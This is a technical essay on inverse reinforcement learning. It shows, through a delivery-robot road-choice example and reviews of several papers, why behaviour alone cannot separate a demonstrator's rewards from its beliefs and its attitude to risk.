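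In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from an agent's preferences, using the convention that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. Under this convention, the ticket values imply a belief of 0.4. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argued in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the resulting probability is unique only given a choice of which prizes have constant value. In their example, the prizes are sums in two currencies and the exchange rate is uncertain. A fixed sum cannot have a constant value in both currencies, and the derived probability depends on which currency is treated as constant.

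State-dependent utility can reproduce the pessimist's valuations but not those of the CVaR robot, which values the crash ticket at 0. If a credit paid in a crash adds nothing to a bet, the no-crash ticket should be worth as much as a guaranteed credit, because the two differ only in a crash. But the CVaR robot values the no-crash ticket at 0.6 and the guaranteed credit at 1. Opposite bets can therefore still show that a robot has no single belief. If a robot does have one, the bets measure it only if the prize is worth the same to the robot whether or not there is a crash.

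### Fixing one reward in advance

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, their version of IRL, worked out what behaviour can identify when the demonstrator's beliefs are correct. The main result is due to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, restates it for IRL. Two rewards produce the same noisy policy under the dynamics p if and only if they differ by

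$$\Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \Phi(s')$$

for some function Φ of the state. The inferred penalty is not a harmless difference of this kind. Under the true dynamics, the robot's real reward favours the fast road, while the reward with the toll favours the safe one.

To single out one reward, economists usually choose an anchor action in each state and assume they know its reward. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine. Kang shows that the observer can then find the other rewards in three steps.

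1. The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities, multiplied by σ, gives the difference between the values of the two actions. The observer compares every action with the anchor in this way.
2. The known reward of the anchor, the probability of choosing it and its dynamics give an equation for V that has exactly one solution.
3. Subtracting the discounted average of V under p from the value of each action gives its reward.

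If the demonstrator has accurate beliefs about the anchor, the second step gives the anchor's true V, and the third step produces the penalty derived above. At the fork, an observer who uses the safe road as the anchor infers a penalty of 9 on the fast road. An observer who instead uses the fast road starts from its true value of 7 and adds the 7 by which the robot values the safe road more. That observer concludes that the safe road is worth 14 and that the robot is very fond of it.

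Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor produces wrong rewards even when the model fits the data perfectly. Both descriptions are accurate. The observer cannot refute a choice of anchor with any record from a single environment, so they need some other reason to trust it.

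### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer can also assume that the reward depends only on the state the demonstrator is in. This rules out a toll on one road at the fork, because a toll depends on the action taken. According to Kang, such a reward is identifiable up to an added constant if the expression above is the same for every action in each state only when Φ is constant. This requires different actions to lead to sufficiently different futures.

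The fork does not offer enough variety to identify the rewards. The observer learns only how much the robot prefers one road to the other, and a crash worth −110 explains that preference just as well as a safe arrival worth 0 does.

Adding a third road can expose a false belief. Suppose the fast road and the new road both have a true crash probability of 0.1, but the robot overestimates the probability only for the fast road. It values the fast road at −2 and the new one at 7. Both roads lead to the same states with the same probabilities, so no reward that depends only on the state can explain the difference. An observer who allowed for tolls would miss the false belief, since a toll of 9 on the fast road and none on the new one would explain the difference exactly.

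Uniform pessimism passes this test. A robot that overstates every crash probability fourfold behaves like an accurate robot that assigns −110 to a crash, as long as no road has a true crash probability above 0.25.

Adversarial IRL uses neural networks to separate a reward that transfers to new conditions from a correction that depends on the dynamics. Rawat and Rust describe a test on a simulated four-legged ant with two of its legs disabled. An agent trained with an older imitation method failed completely, while an agent trained on the reward from adversarial IRL learned a new crawling gait. But Kang shows that the method's theoretical guarantee requires that the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are well connected and training reaches an exact optimum. Under deterministic dynamics the demonstrator faces no actual risk, so the guarantee does not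 cover a robot facing a 10 percent chance of a crash.

### Watching the demonstrator in several environments

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to identify the reward up to an added constant. The environments must have the same reward but differ enough in their dynamics or discount factors to separate immediate rewards from the value of future states. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator plans with the true dynamics of each environment and the observer knows these dynamics and the amount of noise. Even then, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward if the two environments are too similar.

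If the demonstrator is pessimistic, a second environment may strengthen the wrong conclusion. Suppose the observer watches the robot that overstates crash probabilities fourfold assess another road, where the true crash probability is 0.04. The robot values this road at 5.2. A toll of 9 would give 8.8 − 9 = −0.2, which doesn't match, so the observer can reject the toll. A crash worth −110 gives 9.6 − 4.4 = 5.2, which does match. If the observer also knows that a safe arrival is worth 10 and assumes the same toll on both roads, this incorrect reward is the only one that fits.

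The theorem allows that no reward may fit both environments, in which case some assumption is false. A robot that multiplies the odds of a crash by six values the same two roads at −2 and 4. The observer can still explain these values with a crash worth −90 and a toll of 2. On a third road with a true crash probability of 0.02, this reward gives a value of 6, but the robot values the road at about 6.7. The observer can therefore tell from three roads that this robot does not fit the standard model, but not whether its beliefs or its attitude to risk are responsible.

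### What an assistant would do with the inferred reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish between using IRL to imitate a demonstrator and using it to build an assistant that serves the demonstrator. Building the assistant requires learning the demonstrator's actual preferences, while for imitation any inferred reward that produces good imitation is enough.

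An assistant can cause harm even in the original environment. By construction, the inferred reward makes the demonstrator's policy optimal under the true dynamics. Even if the assistant knows that the true crash probability is 0.1, it will take the safe road for the pessimistic robot and give up an average reward of 2 on every trip, because it treats the robot's mistake as a preference.

In new situations, the harm depends on where the observer put the penalty. The last column of the table shows the most an assistant would give up to prevent a crash that is otherwise certain, when the alternative is worth 0.

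| Reward the assistant uses | Value of the fast road, crash probability 0.1 | Value of the fast road, no crashes | Highest payment to prevent a certain crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward: arrival 10, crash −20 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| True outcome rewards plus a toll of 9 | −2 | 1 | 20 |
| Arrival 10, crash −110 | −2 | 10 | 110 |
| Arrival 0, crash −20 | −2 | 0 | 20 |
| Arrival 6.67, crash −80 | −2 | 6.67 | 80 |

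Suppose the robot is parked and a runaway trolley is certain to hit it, giving a reward of −20. Putting up a barrier would prevent the crash but give a reward of −60. An assistant that learned a crash reward of −110 puts up the barrier and leaves the robot 40 worse off. An assistant that learned the toll does not put it up. But if engineers make the fast road completely safe, the assistant that learned the toll values that road at only 1, so it keeps to the safe road and loses 5 in reward on every trip.

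Some predictions are the same wherever the inferred reward places the penalty. If the operator pays a bonus for taking the fast road and nothing else changes, all four inferred rewards imply that the robot will switch when the bonus exceeds 7. This prediction is correct for both the pessimist and the CVaR robot. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that important classes of predictions under changed conditions are robust in this way, even when behaviour does not identify the reward.

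Planners who use such models often want to predict larger changes. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review IRL and related methods for predicting how people travel. They warn that a reward that reproduces current routes may give poor predictions about a new toll or a road closure, because a flexible reward can include the effects of congestion, data errors and routes that were unavailable to the traveller. They find only limited evidence so far from actual interventions or from applying a model to a different road network.

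### How large can the error be?

Skalse and Abate measure how misleading an inferred reward is by its distance from the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies in the same order. A model of the demonstrator is robust to a particular mistake, up to a chosen error, if the inferred reward is within that distance of the true one, whatever the true reward is. They conclude that very mild mistakes in the model can lead IRL to very large errors in the reward.

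Even slightly wrong beliefs can cause this. Suppose two robots believe the crash probability is 0.11, when it is really 0.10. The first robot's reward is 4 for every trip on the fast road, whether or not it crashes. The second's is 114 for a safe arrival and −886 for a crash, so its expected reward under its beliefs is also 0.89 × 114 − 0.11 × 886 = 4. Both take the safe road, which gives a reward of 5. At the true probability, the fast road's expected reward is still 4 for the first robot but 14 for the second. The observer sees identical behaviour and must infer the same reward for both robots, although the first would do better on the safe road and the second on the fast one.

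The stakes in this example are extreme. If the observer can assume that the two outcomes differ in value by at most 60, an error of one percentage point in the crash probability changes the value of the road by at most 0.6. Skalse and Abate allow such restrictions on the possible rewards in their framework. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who tried many models of human behaviour from psychology. Wrong models also caused large errors in the inferred reward there, but these errors shrank as the models became more accurate. So an observer who corrects only part of a model may still benefit, even though the worst case is bad.

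### Can any reward explain any behaviour?

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who makes no assumptions about how the demonstrator plans. They describe a demonstrator as a reward and a planner, which is a function that turns any reward into a policy. False beliefs, risk aversion and every other bias are part of the planner. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. They prove this with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the given policy.

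An assistant that knows this little cannot rule out a large loss. A policy's loss is how much less reward it gets than the best policy. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward function. For example, if two roads each have an unknown reward between −1 and 1, always choosing the same road could give 2 less than choosing the better one. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other rule guarantees a smaller loss.

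One might expect simplicity to help, as it does in many other learning problems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Every pair that explains the policy also generates it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd explanations come very close to this minimum:

- The demonstrator wants nothing and follows the policy regardless.
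- It gets a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and it looks only one step ahead.
- It has the opposite reward, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program that describes the policy needs only a few extra lines to describe any of these. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in any explanation also gives another explanation of about the same complexity. Preferring simple explanations is therefore not enough to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

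Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, because they must specify how strong each bias is and when it occurs. They offer this as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the correct explanation could have the shortest program.

Choosing between pessimism and risk aversion is a narrower problem. At the fork, an observer can rule out the absurd pairs of planner and reward by assuming only that the robot prefers a safe arrival to a crash and tries to get what it wants. The robot's caution could still come from a false belief, risk aversion or a reward that penalises crashes more heavily. The first two explanations share the same reward and differ only in the planner, so an observer who cares only about the reward doesn't have to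 choose between them.

The common reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that modest assumptions make inference possible again, and the two researchers share this hope. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. They think this shows that people share assumptions beyond simplicity.

At the fork, one such assumption is enough to recover the reward. If the observer knows from repair bills and lost deliveries that the robot loses 20 in a crash, knows the other two rewards, and rules out a toll, the gap of 9 must come from the planner. The observer still cannot tell whether a false belief or risk aversion caused the gap, but an assistant with the correct reward would give up no more than 20 to prevent a crash that was otherwise certain.

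## Can an observer infer the risk attitude along with the reward?

Standard reward inference assumes a risk-neutral demonstrator, so it attributes all cautious behaviour to the reward. Several newer methods drop this assumption and estimate a risk attitude as well. They still need an assumption about the demonstrator's beliefs, and if that assumption is wrong, the estimated risk attitude may instead reflect the demonstrator's mistaken beliefs.

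### Cutting down the risk envelope

The most general of these methods uses the fact that a coherent agent maximises its worst expected reward over a risk envelope. Majumdar and colleagues introduced the method, and *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended it. In the basic form, the observer knows the reward and the possible outcomes and tries to infer the envelope. The demonstrator chooses its action from a continuous range, such as a range of speeds. The procedure, converted here from costs to rewards, has four steps.

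1. Start with the set of all probability distributions over the outcomes.
2. For an observed action, find the distributions in the set under which no small change to the action would raise its expected reward.
3. Among these distributions, find the one that gives the action the lowest expected reward. Call this reward τ.
4. Remove every distribution that gives the action an expected reward below τ, then move on to the next demonstration.

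Because the unknowns are the probabilities, the calculation in steps 2 and 3 is a linear programme whether the reward is linear or curved in the action, and computers can solve it quickly. Each demonstration rules out all the probabilities on one side of a plane.

The cuts never remove any part of the true envelope. At the demonstrator's best action, some distribution in the envelope passes the test in step 2 and gives the action exactly the demonstrator's value for it, so τ is at most that value. Every distribution in the envelope gives the action an expected reward at least as high as that value, and therefore at least τ. After any number of demonstrations, the remaining set is an outer approximation, which contains the true envelope and may be larger.

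Suppose the delivery robot can send any share u of its load by the fast road. A safe arrival gives a reward of 10u and a crash gives −20u, and handling subtracts 5u² either way. At a crash probability of q, the expected reward is (10 − 30q)u − 5u², which is highest at u = 1 − 3q. A robot that knows the probability is 0.1 and uses CVaR at a level of 0.5 plans as if it were 0.2, so it sends a share of 0.4. The observer infers that 0.4 is the best share only if q = 0.2, where its expected reward is 0.8. At any higher crash probability, the same share has an expected reward below 0.8, so the observer rules those probabilities out. The interval from 0 to 0.2 remains, which is exactly this robot's envelope.

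A risk-neutral robot that believes the crash probability is 0.2 also sends 0.4, so the observer infers the same interval, although this robot's true envelope contains only 0.2. More observations of this kind would not help, because a crash is always the bad outcome for the load.

Suppose the robot can also bet on another vehicle's crash at the same odds. It chooses a stake s, which wins 9s if the vehicle crashes and loses s if it doesn't, with a fee of 5s² either way. A risk-neutral robot's best stake is q − 0.1 when q is at least 0.1. The pessimist therefore stakes 0.1, and the observer removes every probability below 0.2, the rest of the interval. The CVaR robot stakes nothing, which removes no probabilities. The procedure can thus distinguish a single belief from a wider envelope, but only if the demonstrations include situations that reverse the ranking of the outcomes, like the opposite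 bets discussed earlier.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Singh and colleagues prove that this method's predictions converge to the demonstrator's actions. They assume infinitely many optimal demonstrations, from states that come arbitrarily close to every state in some region. In each outcome, the reward must vary continuously with the state and be strictly concave in the action, meaning that its graph always curves downwards. The costs must also have bounded level sets, which ensures that a best action exists. Under these conditions, the estimated envelope leads to the same action as the true one in every state of the region.

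The theorem does not guarantee that the two envelopes are equal. If the region contains only loads on the fast road, the interval from 0 to 0.2 predicts every choice the pessimistic robot makes in that region. But the same interval would wrongly predict that this robot refuses to bet on a crash.

The proof relies heavily on strict concavity, which makes the best action unique. Without concavity, the method still gives an outer approximation, but it is not known whether its predictions converge. The method does not cover the choice between the safe and fast roads at all, because a choice between two roads cannot be changed by a small amount.

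In a simulation, the prediction error on 30 new demonstrations became small after about 10 training examples, while approximating the envelope took about twice as many. An observer can therefore accurately predict what a demonstrator will do before knowing the demonstrator's envelope.

### When the reward is unknown too

When the observer doesn't know the reward either, Singh and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of known features, such as damage and delay, with unknown weights. They require the weights to add up to 1 because the observer cannot infer the overall scale of a coherent agent's rewards from its choices.

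Expected reward now contains products of two unknowns, the probability v_j of each outcome and the weight c_h of each feature, so the problem is no longer linear. Treating each product as a single unknown, z_jh = v_j c_h, makes it linear again. The observer then narrows down a set of possible tables of these products instead of a set of distributions. This set is enough to predict actions, even if the observer never separates the probabilities from the weights.

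The probabilities and weights look easy to separate. The weights add up to 1, so summing the products for one outcome gives its probability. The probabilities also add up to 1, so summing the products for one feature gives its weight. For example, a crash probability of 0.2 and a weight of 0.7 on damage give these products:

| | Damage | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
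| No crash | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

Every row of this table is a multiple of the same list of weights, which means the table has rank one. The linear programme cannot enforce this condition, because the condition is not linear or even convex. The programme would also accept a table with 0.2 and 0 in the first row and 0.5 and 0.3 in the second, which has the same totals. That table describes an agent that cares only about damage if there is a crash, but about both damage and delay if there isn't. The method drops the rank condition, so the weights can depend on the outcome, which brings back the problem of state-dependent utility.

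Singh and colleagues suggest checking that the tables at the corners of the estimated set are close to rank one and that they all give similar weights. In a simulation with three features and 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered tightly around the true ones.

Passing these checks may not be enough to separate probabilities from reward weights if a feature occurs in only one outcome. Suppose one feature records a safe arrival and another records a crash. A robot that believes the crash probability is 0.2, with rewards of 10 and −20, values the fast road at 8 − 4 = 4. A robot that believes it is 0.1, with rewards of about 8.9 and −40, also calculates 8 − 4. Both robots' tables have rank exactly one, but no choice among such trips can show which robot is the demonstrator. To separate probabilities from weights, the observer needs features that matter in several outcomes, or a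 reward known from another source.

### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested their approach on ten people in a driving simulator. Each participant followed another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car randomly carried on as before, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. The experimenters described the four manoeuvres and said that they did not depend on what the participant did, but did not reveal the probabilities. After a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to train the model and another to test it.

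The cutting procedure does not work for a task like this, because the conditions for an optimal plan involve the driver's intended responses to all four manoeuvres, and the observer sees only the response to the one that happens. Singh and colleagues therefore used maximum likelihood, searching for the parameters that make the observed driving most probable. They defined the envelope by a lowest and a highest probability for each manoeuvre, and estimated these limits together with the weights of six features, such as the distance to the leading car. The modelled driver looks two manoeuvres ahead, applies the risk measure at each one and chooses with some noise. This version does not guarantee that the estimate contains the true envelope or that it converges.

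Singh and colleagues compared the risk-sensitive model with a risk-neutral model that used the same features and the true probabilities. For the distance to the leading car, the risk-sensitive model reduced the average prediction error for all ten participants, by 2.6 to 22 percent, with a mean of about 11 percent. The reduction was similar for relative speed, except that one participant's error rose slightly. The table shows the three drivers Singh and colleagues discuss in detail.

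| Participant | Estimated envelope | Reduction in distance error | Reduction in speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Braking has a probability of about 0.5 to 0.85, acceleration a very low one | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 5 | Braking has a very low probability, acceleration a wide range | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| 4 | No clear bias and little spread | 2.6% | −0.3% |

The second participant stayed about six car lengths behind, and the fourth about three. In one segment where the second participant had come unusually close, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted that the participant would brake, with a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model gave more probability to paths that closed the gap further.

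Allowing for a risk attitude also changed one driver's inferred reward. For the fifth participant, the weight on not falling too far behind was 0.64 in the risk-sensitive model and 0.23 in the risk-neutral one. For the second participant, the two models gave almost the same weights, so nearly all of the improvement in prediction came from the envelope. The drivers' true weights are unknown, so the only evidence for the risk-sensitive model's weights is that it predicted better.

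Singh and colleagues assume that a demonstrator knows the possible disturbances but not their probabilities, and their method does not use the true probabilities to estimate the envelope. The estimate therefore combines the driver's beliefs with the driver's attitude to risk. If a driver had learned the true probabilities, the envelope would describe an attitude to risk. For a risk-neutral driver with one mistaken belief, the true envelope would be a single point. By the end of the one-minute training, a participant had seen about 40 manoeuvres, roughly 12 of them braking. From that sample, even a careful learner could easily put the probability of braking at 0.2 or 0.4. A driver who was still learning would have no fixed envelope, and the estimate would blend earlier and later beliefs.

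The second participant's envelope would be hard to explain by risk aversion alone. A driver who knew the true odds and used CVaR would have an envelope that contained them, because the adversary can always leave the probabilities unchanged. The estimated range for braking starts at 0.5, above the true value of 0.3. Taken literally, this means the driver overestimated how often the leading car braked.

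However, the lower limit is probably the least reliable part of the estimate. It affects predictions mainly when the follower has dropped so far behind that they would welcome the leading car braking. All four segments in which the risk-neutral model clearly did better for this driver occurred at such distances. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to overfitting and too little training data.

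The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, a risk-neutral driver with mistaken beliefs. Fitting this model, with one distribution per participant, would have shown how much of the improvement required an envelope. Without it, the study shows that risk-neutral planning with accurate beliefs is a poor model of some drivers, but not that risk aversion is the reason.

### Learning a utility function

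Some methods describe risk attitudes with a utility curve instead of an envelope. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the demonstrator maximises the expected utility of its total reward, where "reward" means a raw payoff such as money. The observer knows the rewards and the dynamics and tries to infer the utility function.

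A demonstrator with a curved utility may take its past earnings into account. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, a person can choose €50 for certain or a gamble between €150 and nothing. Someone who has already earned €1,000 may take the gamble, while someone with no earnings may prefer the €50. Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a small five-step task with monetary rewards, after explaining the task in full. Ten of them gave answers that depended on how much they had earned so far. Most IRL methods cannot represent such behaviour. But the behaviour does not show that a demonstrator maximises expected utility, because one that applies CVaR once to its total reward also bases its choices on past rewards.

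Usually many utility functions fit the same behaviour, and Lazzati and Metelli call them the feasible set. For the fork, adding 20 to every reward makes a crash worth 0, the safe road 25 and a safe arrival on the fast road 30. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so we can set U(0) = 0 and U(30) = 30. With a crash probability of 0.1, the fast road has an expected utility of 27, so U(25) must be at least 27 for a robot that takes the safe road. Any increasing curve that meets this condition is in the feasible set. A straight line gives U(25) = 25, so it is excluded.

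Utilities in the set can imply different choices in new situations. If the crash probability falls to 0.05, the fast road's expected utility rises to 28.5. A robot with U(25) = 28 would switch to the fast road, but one with U(25) = 29 would not. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two feasible utilities can have no optimal policy in common after the dynamics or the rewards change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost optimal under one feasible utility can be clearly worse than the best policy under another, so imitating the demonstrator's attitude can go wrong there too.

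Observing the demonstrator in more environments shrinks the set of possible utilities. If the observer varies the crash probability and finds that the robot switches roads at p, then U(25) = 30(1 − p). Repeating this with other certain rewards traces out the whole utility curve. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility is unique if the observer knows all the optimal policies for every possible choice of dynamics and rewards, given at least three states, two actions and two steps. No observer could collect that much data, but the result shows that the ambiguity comes from a lack of variety in the environments.

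They also provide two algorithms for limited data. One checks whether a proposed utility fits by calculating how much expected utility the demonstrator's behaviour would lose compared with the best policy. The other searches for a utility that makes this loss small. When they ran the search on one participant's answers, it converged fastest with very large steps. They suggest this is because so many utilities fit the behaviour in a single environment.

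All of this assumes that the demonstrator plans with the true dynamics. Suppose the robot is risk-neutral but believes every crash is twice as likely as it is. It switches roads at a true crash probability of 1/12, where it expects 30 × (1 − 2/12) = 25. The observer concludes that U(25) = 27.5 and that the robot is risk-averse. More data on this choice would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

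The observer can detect the mistake in a different kind of environment. The same procedure gives U(10) = 20 and U(27) = 28.5 for this robot. Suppose the crash is replaced with a milder one worth 10, again with a true probability of 0.1, and the alternative is 27 for certain. Under the inferred curve, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, which is more than 28.5, so the observer predicts that the robot will gamble. But the robot expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 from the gamble and takes the 27. No utility function fits all of these choices, so the observer can reject the model.

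A robot that has accurate beliefs and uses CVaR at a level of 0.5 makes the same choices. A utility that fits everywhere would support the method's assumptions, but if none does, an observer can't tell from that alone whether the demonstrator's beliefs or its attitude to risk is the cause.

### Designing the questions

An observer who controls the environment can learn more by choosing which questions to ask. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, imagine an automated financial adviser that asks a client to choose between investments and sets the probabilities in each question. The adviser starts with a finite list of candidates, each consisting of a reward function and a weighted average of CVaR at different levels, plus a discount factor for decisions over time.

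They prove that for any two different candidates, some question has no answer that is optimal for both, provided at least three outcomes have different rewards. With only two, the adviser learns nothing, because every candidate prefers the option more likely to give the better outcome.

The fork has three outcomes if we include the safe road's certain reward of 5. If the crash probability is 0.06, two candidates with the original rewards, one using CVaR at a level of 0.25 and the other at 0.5, value the fast road at 2.8 and 6.4, so only the second takes it. An adviser could rule out one of them by asking which road the driver would take at that crash probability.

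Cheng and colleagues lower a candidate's weight gradually instead of eliminating it. They calculate each candidate's regret, which is how much worse the observed answer is than that candidate's best answer, and give the candidate a weight proportional to exp(−k × total regret), where the constant k sets how fast the weights change. They think this may make the method more tolerant of mistaken answers. But the weights can change slowly. In the example, refusing the fast road has a regret of 1.4 for the second candidate, or about 0.047 if rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With k = 4, the value in their main simulations, one refusal lowers this candidate's weight only from 0.5 to about 0.45.

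If the true candidate is on the list and the person always answers optimally, that candidate's weight approaches 1 even when the questions are random. In a simulation with 36 candidates, this took up to 5,000 rounds with random questions, and was much faster when each question was chosen to separate the leading candidates. A larger k speeds up learning but can make the adviser settle on the wrong candidate. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will answer hundreds of questions, but they prove that if the reward function is known, one question with as many options as there are candidates can in principle identify the right candidate.

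The method assumes that the client accepts the stated probabilities. Suppose a client with a CVaR level of 0.5 secretly doubles every stated crash probability. At a fork with a stated crash probability of up to 0.25, this client makes the same choices as a client who accepts the stated probability and has a level of 0.25. If the list contains only the levels 0.25 and 0.5 and the adviser asks only about forks in that range, the weight on 0.25 approaches 1, even though the client's actual level is 0.5.

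A learner's high confidence is therefore not evidence that its assumptions are correct. In another simulation, Cheng and colleagues gave the agent a risk parameter halfway between two of the learner's 21 candidates. One way of designing the questions led the learner to settle on the closest candidate, while random questions left it undecided. Settling on the closest candidate does little harm when that candidate is almost right. The error is more serious if the agent's beliefs are wrong and every candidate assumes accurate beliefs.

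### Noisy answers

People also give inconsistent answers when they are tired or nearly indifferent. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) allows for this. The observer again has a finite list of candidates and asks people to choose between two options, such as two portfolios with stated odds of loss. The candidates are distortion riskmetrics, a broad family that includes CVaR as well as value at risk and measures of spread, neither of which is coherent.

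Each answer raises the probability of every candidate that predicted it by the same factor, relative to every candidate that did not, so the ranking depends only on how many answers each candidate predicted correctly. Suppose a person gives the answer that matches their true attitude 80 percent of the time. After 30 questions on which the true candidate and a rival disagree, the true candidate will have predicted about 24 answers correctly and the rival about 6.

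Liu and colleagues prove that the weight on the true candidate approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of questions grows. Their proof requires that the true candidate is on the list, that no candidate is ever indifferent between the two options, and that the person gives the preferred answer with a probability at least some fixed margin above one half. The noise in the person's answers can otherwise follow any pattern.

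The guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose there are ten candidates, the person answers correctly at least 80 percent of the time, and the observer uses one question in ten to separate a random pair of candidates. At 95 percent confidence, the bound on the error becomes informative, by falling below 1, only after about 200 million questions. The bound is so loose because the proof counts only the random questions that happen to target the right pair. The algorithm may need far fewer questions, as the 30-question example suggests, but the theorem does not show how many.

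Mistaken beliefs also don't count as noise in this theorem. The client who doubles the stated probabilities has a level of 0.5 and should accept the fast road at a stated crash probability of 0.06, but refuses it almost every time. The probability that the client gives the answer matching their true attitude is therefore well below one half. Repeating the question makes the observer more confident in the wrong candidate, because the client errs in the same direction each time.

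The observer could add candidates with mistaken beliefs to the list, such as one with a level of 0.5 that doubles crash probabilities. At a stated probability of 0.06, however, this candidate has the same envelope as an accurate one with a level of 0.25. So the observer again needs a bet unrelated to the road, on something that the client judges correctly. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and the client can see that 60 of the 100 balls are red. The ticket is worth 0.2 at a level of 0.5, because the worst half of the draws contains all 40 losing balls and 10 winning ones, and nothing at a level of 0.25, because the worst quarter contains only losing balls.

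## Can the demonstrator's beliefs be measured separately?

Methods that infer a risk attitude usually assume what the demonstrator believes. An observer can instead fix the reward and the risk attitude, and estimate the beliefs from the demonstrator's behaviour or from its answers to questions about how likely something is.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) splits the problem into two stages. The observer first watches a person attempt tasks with known goals, and works out what the person believes about the effects of their actions. The observer then uses these beliefs to infer the person's goals in new tasks.

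1. For each known task, write the value of every action in terms of the known reward and the unknown believed dynamics, using the Bellman equation for noisy choice.
2. Convert these values into the probability of each action.
3. Search for the believed dynamics, the same in every task, that make the observed actions most probable.
4. In a new task, run ordinary reward inference with the believed dynamics in place of the true ones.

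A single known task is not enough to identify a person's beliefs. If the person is steering towards a target, the observer can explain every action by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight there. Several tasks with different targets rule out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the expected results to ones that some action could actually produce. They note that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn.

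The tests used simulated demonstrators with false beliefs in a small grid world. Standard IRL failed to learn the reward, but succeeded when it used the beliefs from the first stage. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as nine known tasks. The players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm found that a slower version of the game explained their actions better than the real one. To help the players, a program used this model to work out where they expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. With this help, the players landed successfully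 more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The players' success suggests the model was useful, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model described their beliefs. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 percent, and a slower craft may be easier to fly whatever the player believes. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler model because planning with the real one is too demanding.

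This method does not include risk attitudes. For tasks with continuous states, such as Lunar Lander, Reddy and colleagues used a deterministic model of beliefs, in which the player expects only one result from each action and so faces no risk.

In a risky task, the method could mistake risk aversion for a false belief. For example, an observer who knew the rewards at the delivery robot's fork would conclude that the robot with a CVaR level of 0.25 believes the crash probability is 0.4. This error is harmless as long as a crash remains the worse outcome. If the robot carries a new cargo and is indifferent between the roads, the observer solves 0.6x − 0.4 × 20 = 5 and correctly infers that a safe arrival is worth about 21.7. But if the new task is a bet on another vehicle's crash, the robot prefers any certain reward to the bet, however large the prize, and the observer would wrongly conclude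 that the prize is worthless to the robot.

### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

Inverse rational control, Wu and Schrater's method, estimates the demonstrator's beliefs and rewards together. Their simulated animal looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the colour of each box is an unreliable sign of whether it contains food. The animal knows how the task works but has some of the numbers wrong. For example, it believes food appears in the first box with probability 0.2 at each step, but the true probability is 0.15. Opening a box reduces its reward by 0.3 and each move reduces it by 0.2, where a piece of food is worth 1. The observer searches for the beliefs and rewards that make the animal's actions most probable, and in the simulation this recovered both.

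The method works because it leaves few unknowns. The observer already knows the structure of the task and how the animal plans, and has to infer only ten numbers: six for the animal's beliefs, three for its costs and other rewards, and one for the amount of noise in its choices.

In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), Kwon, Schrater and colleagues extended the approach to continuous movement and to agents whose noisy sensations are hidden from the observer. They first train a neural network to act well under a range of possible beliefs and rewards, then look for the combination that best explains the observed actions. They tested this on simulated agents because a real animal's true beliefs are unknown. Both versions assume that the agent maximises expected reward, so an observer who used them on a risk-averse animal would have to attribute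 its caution to its beliefs or its rewards.

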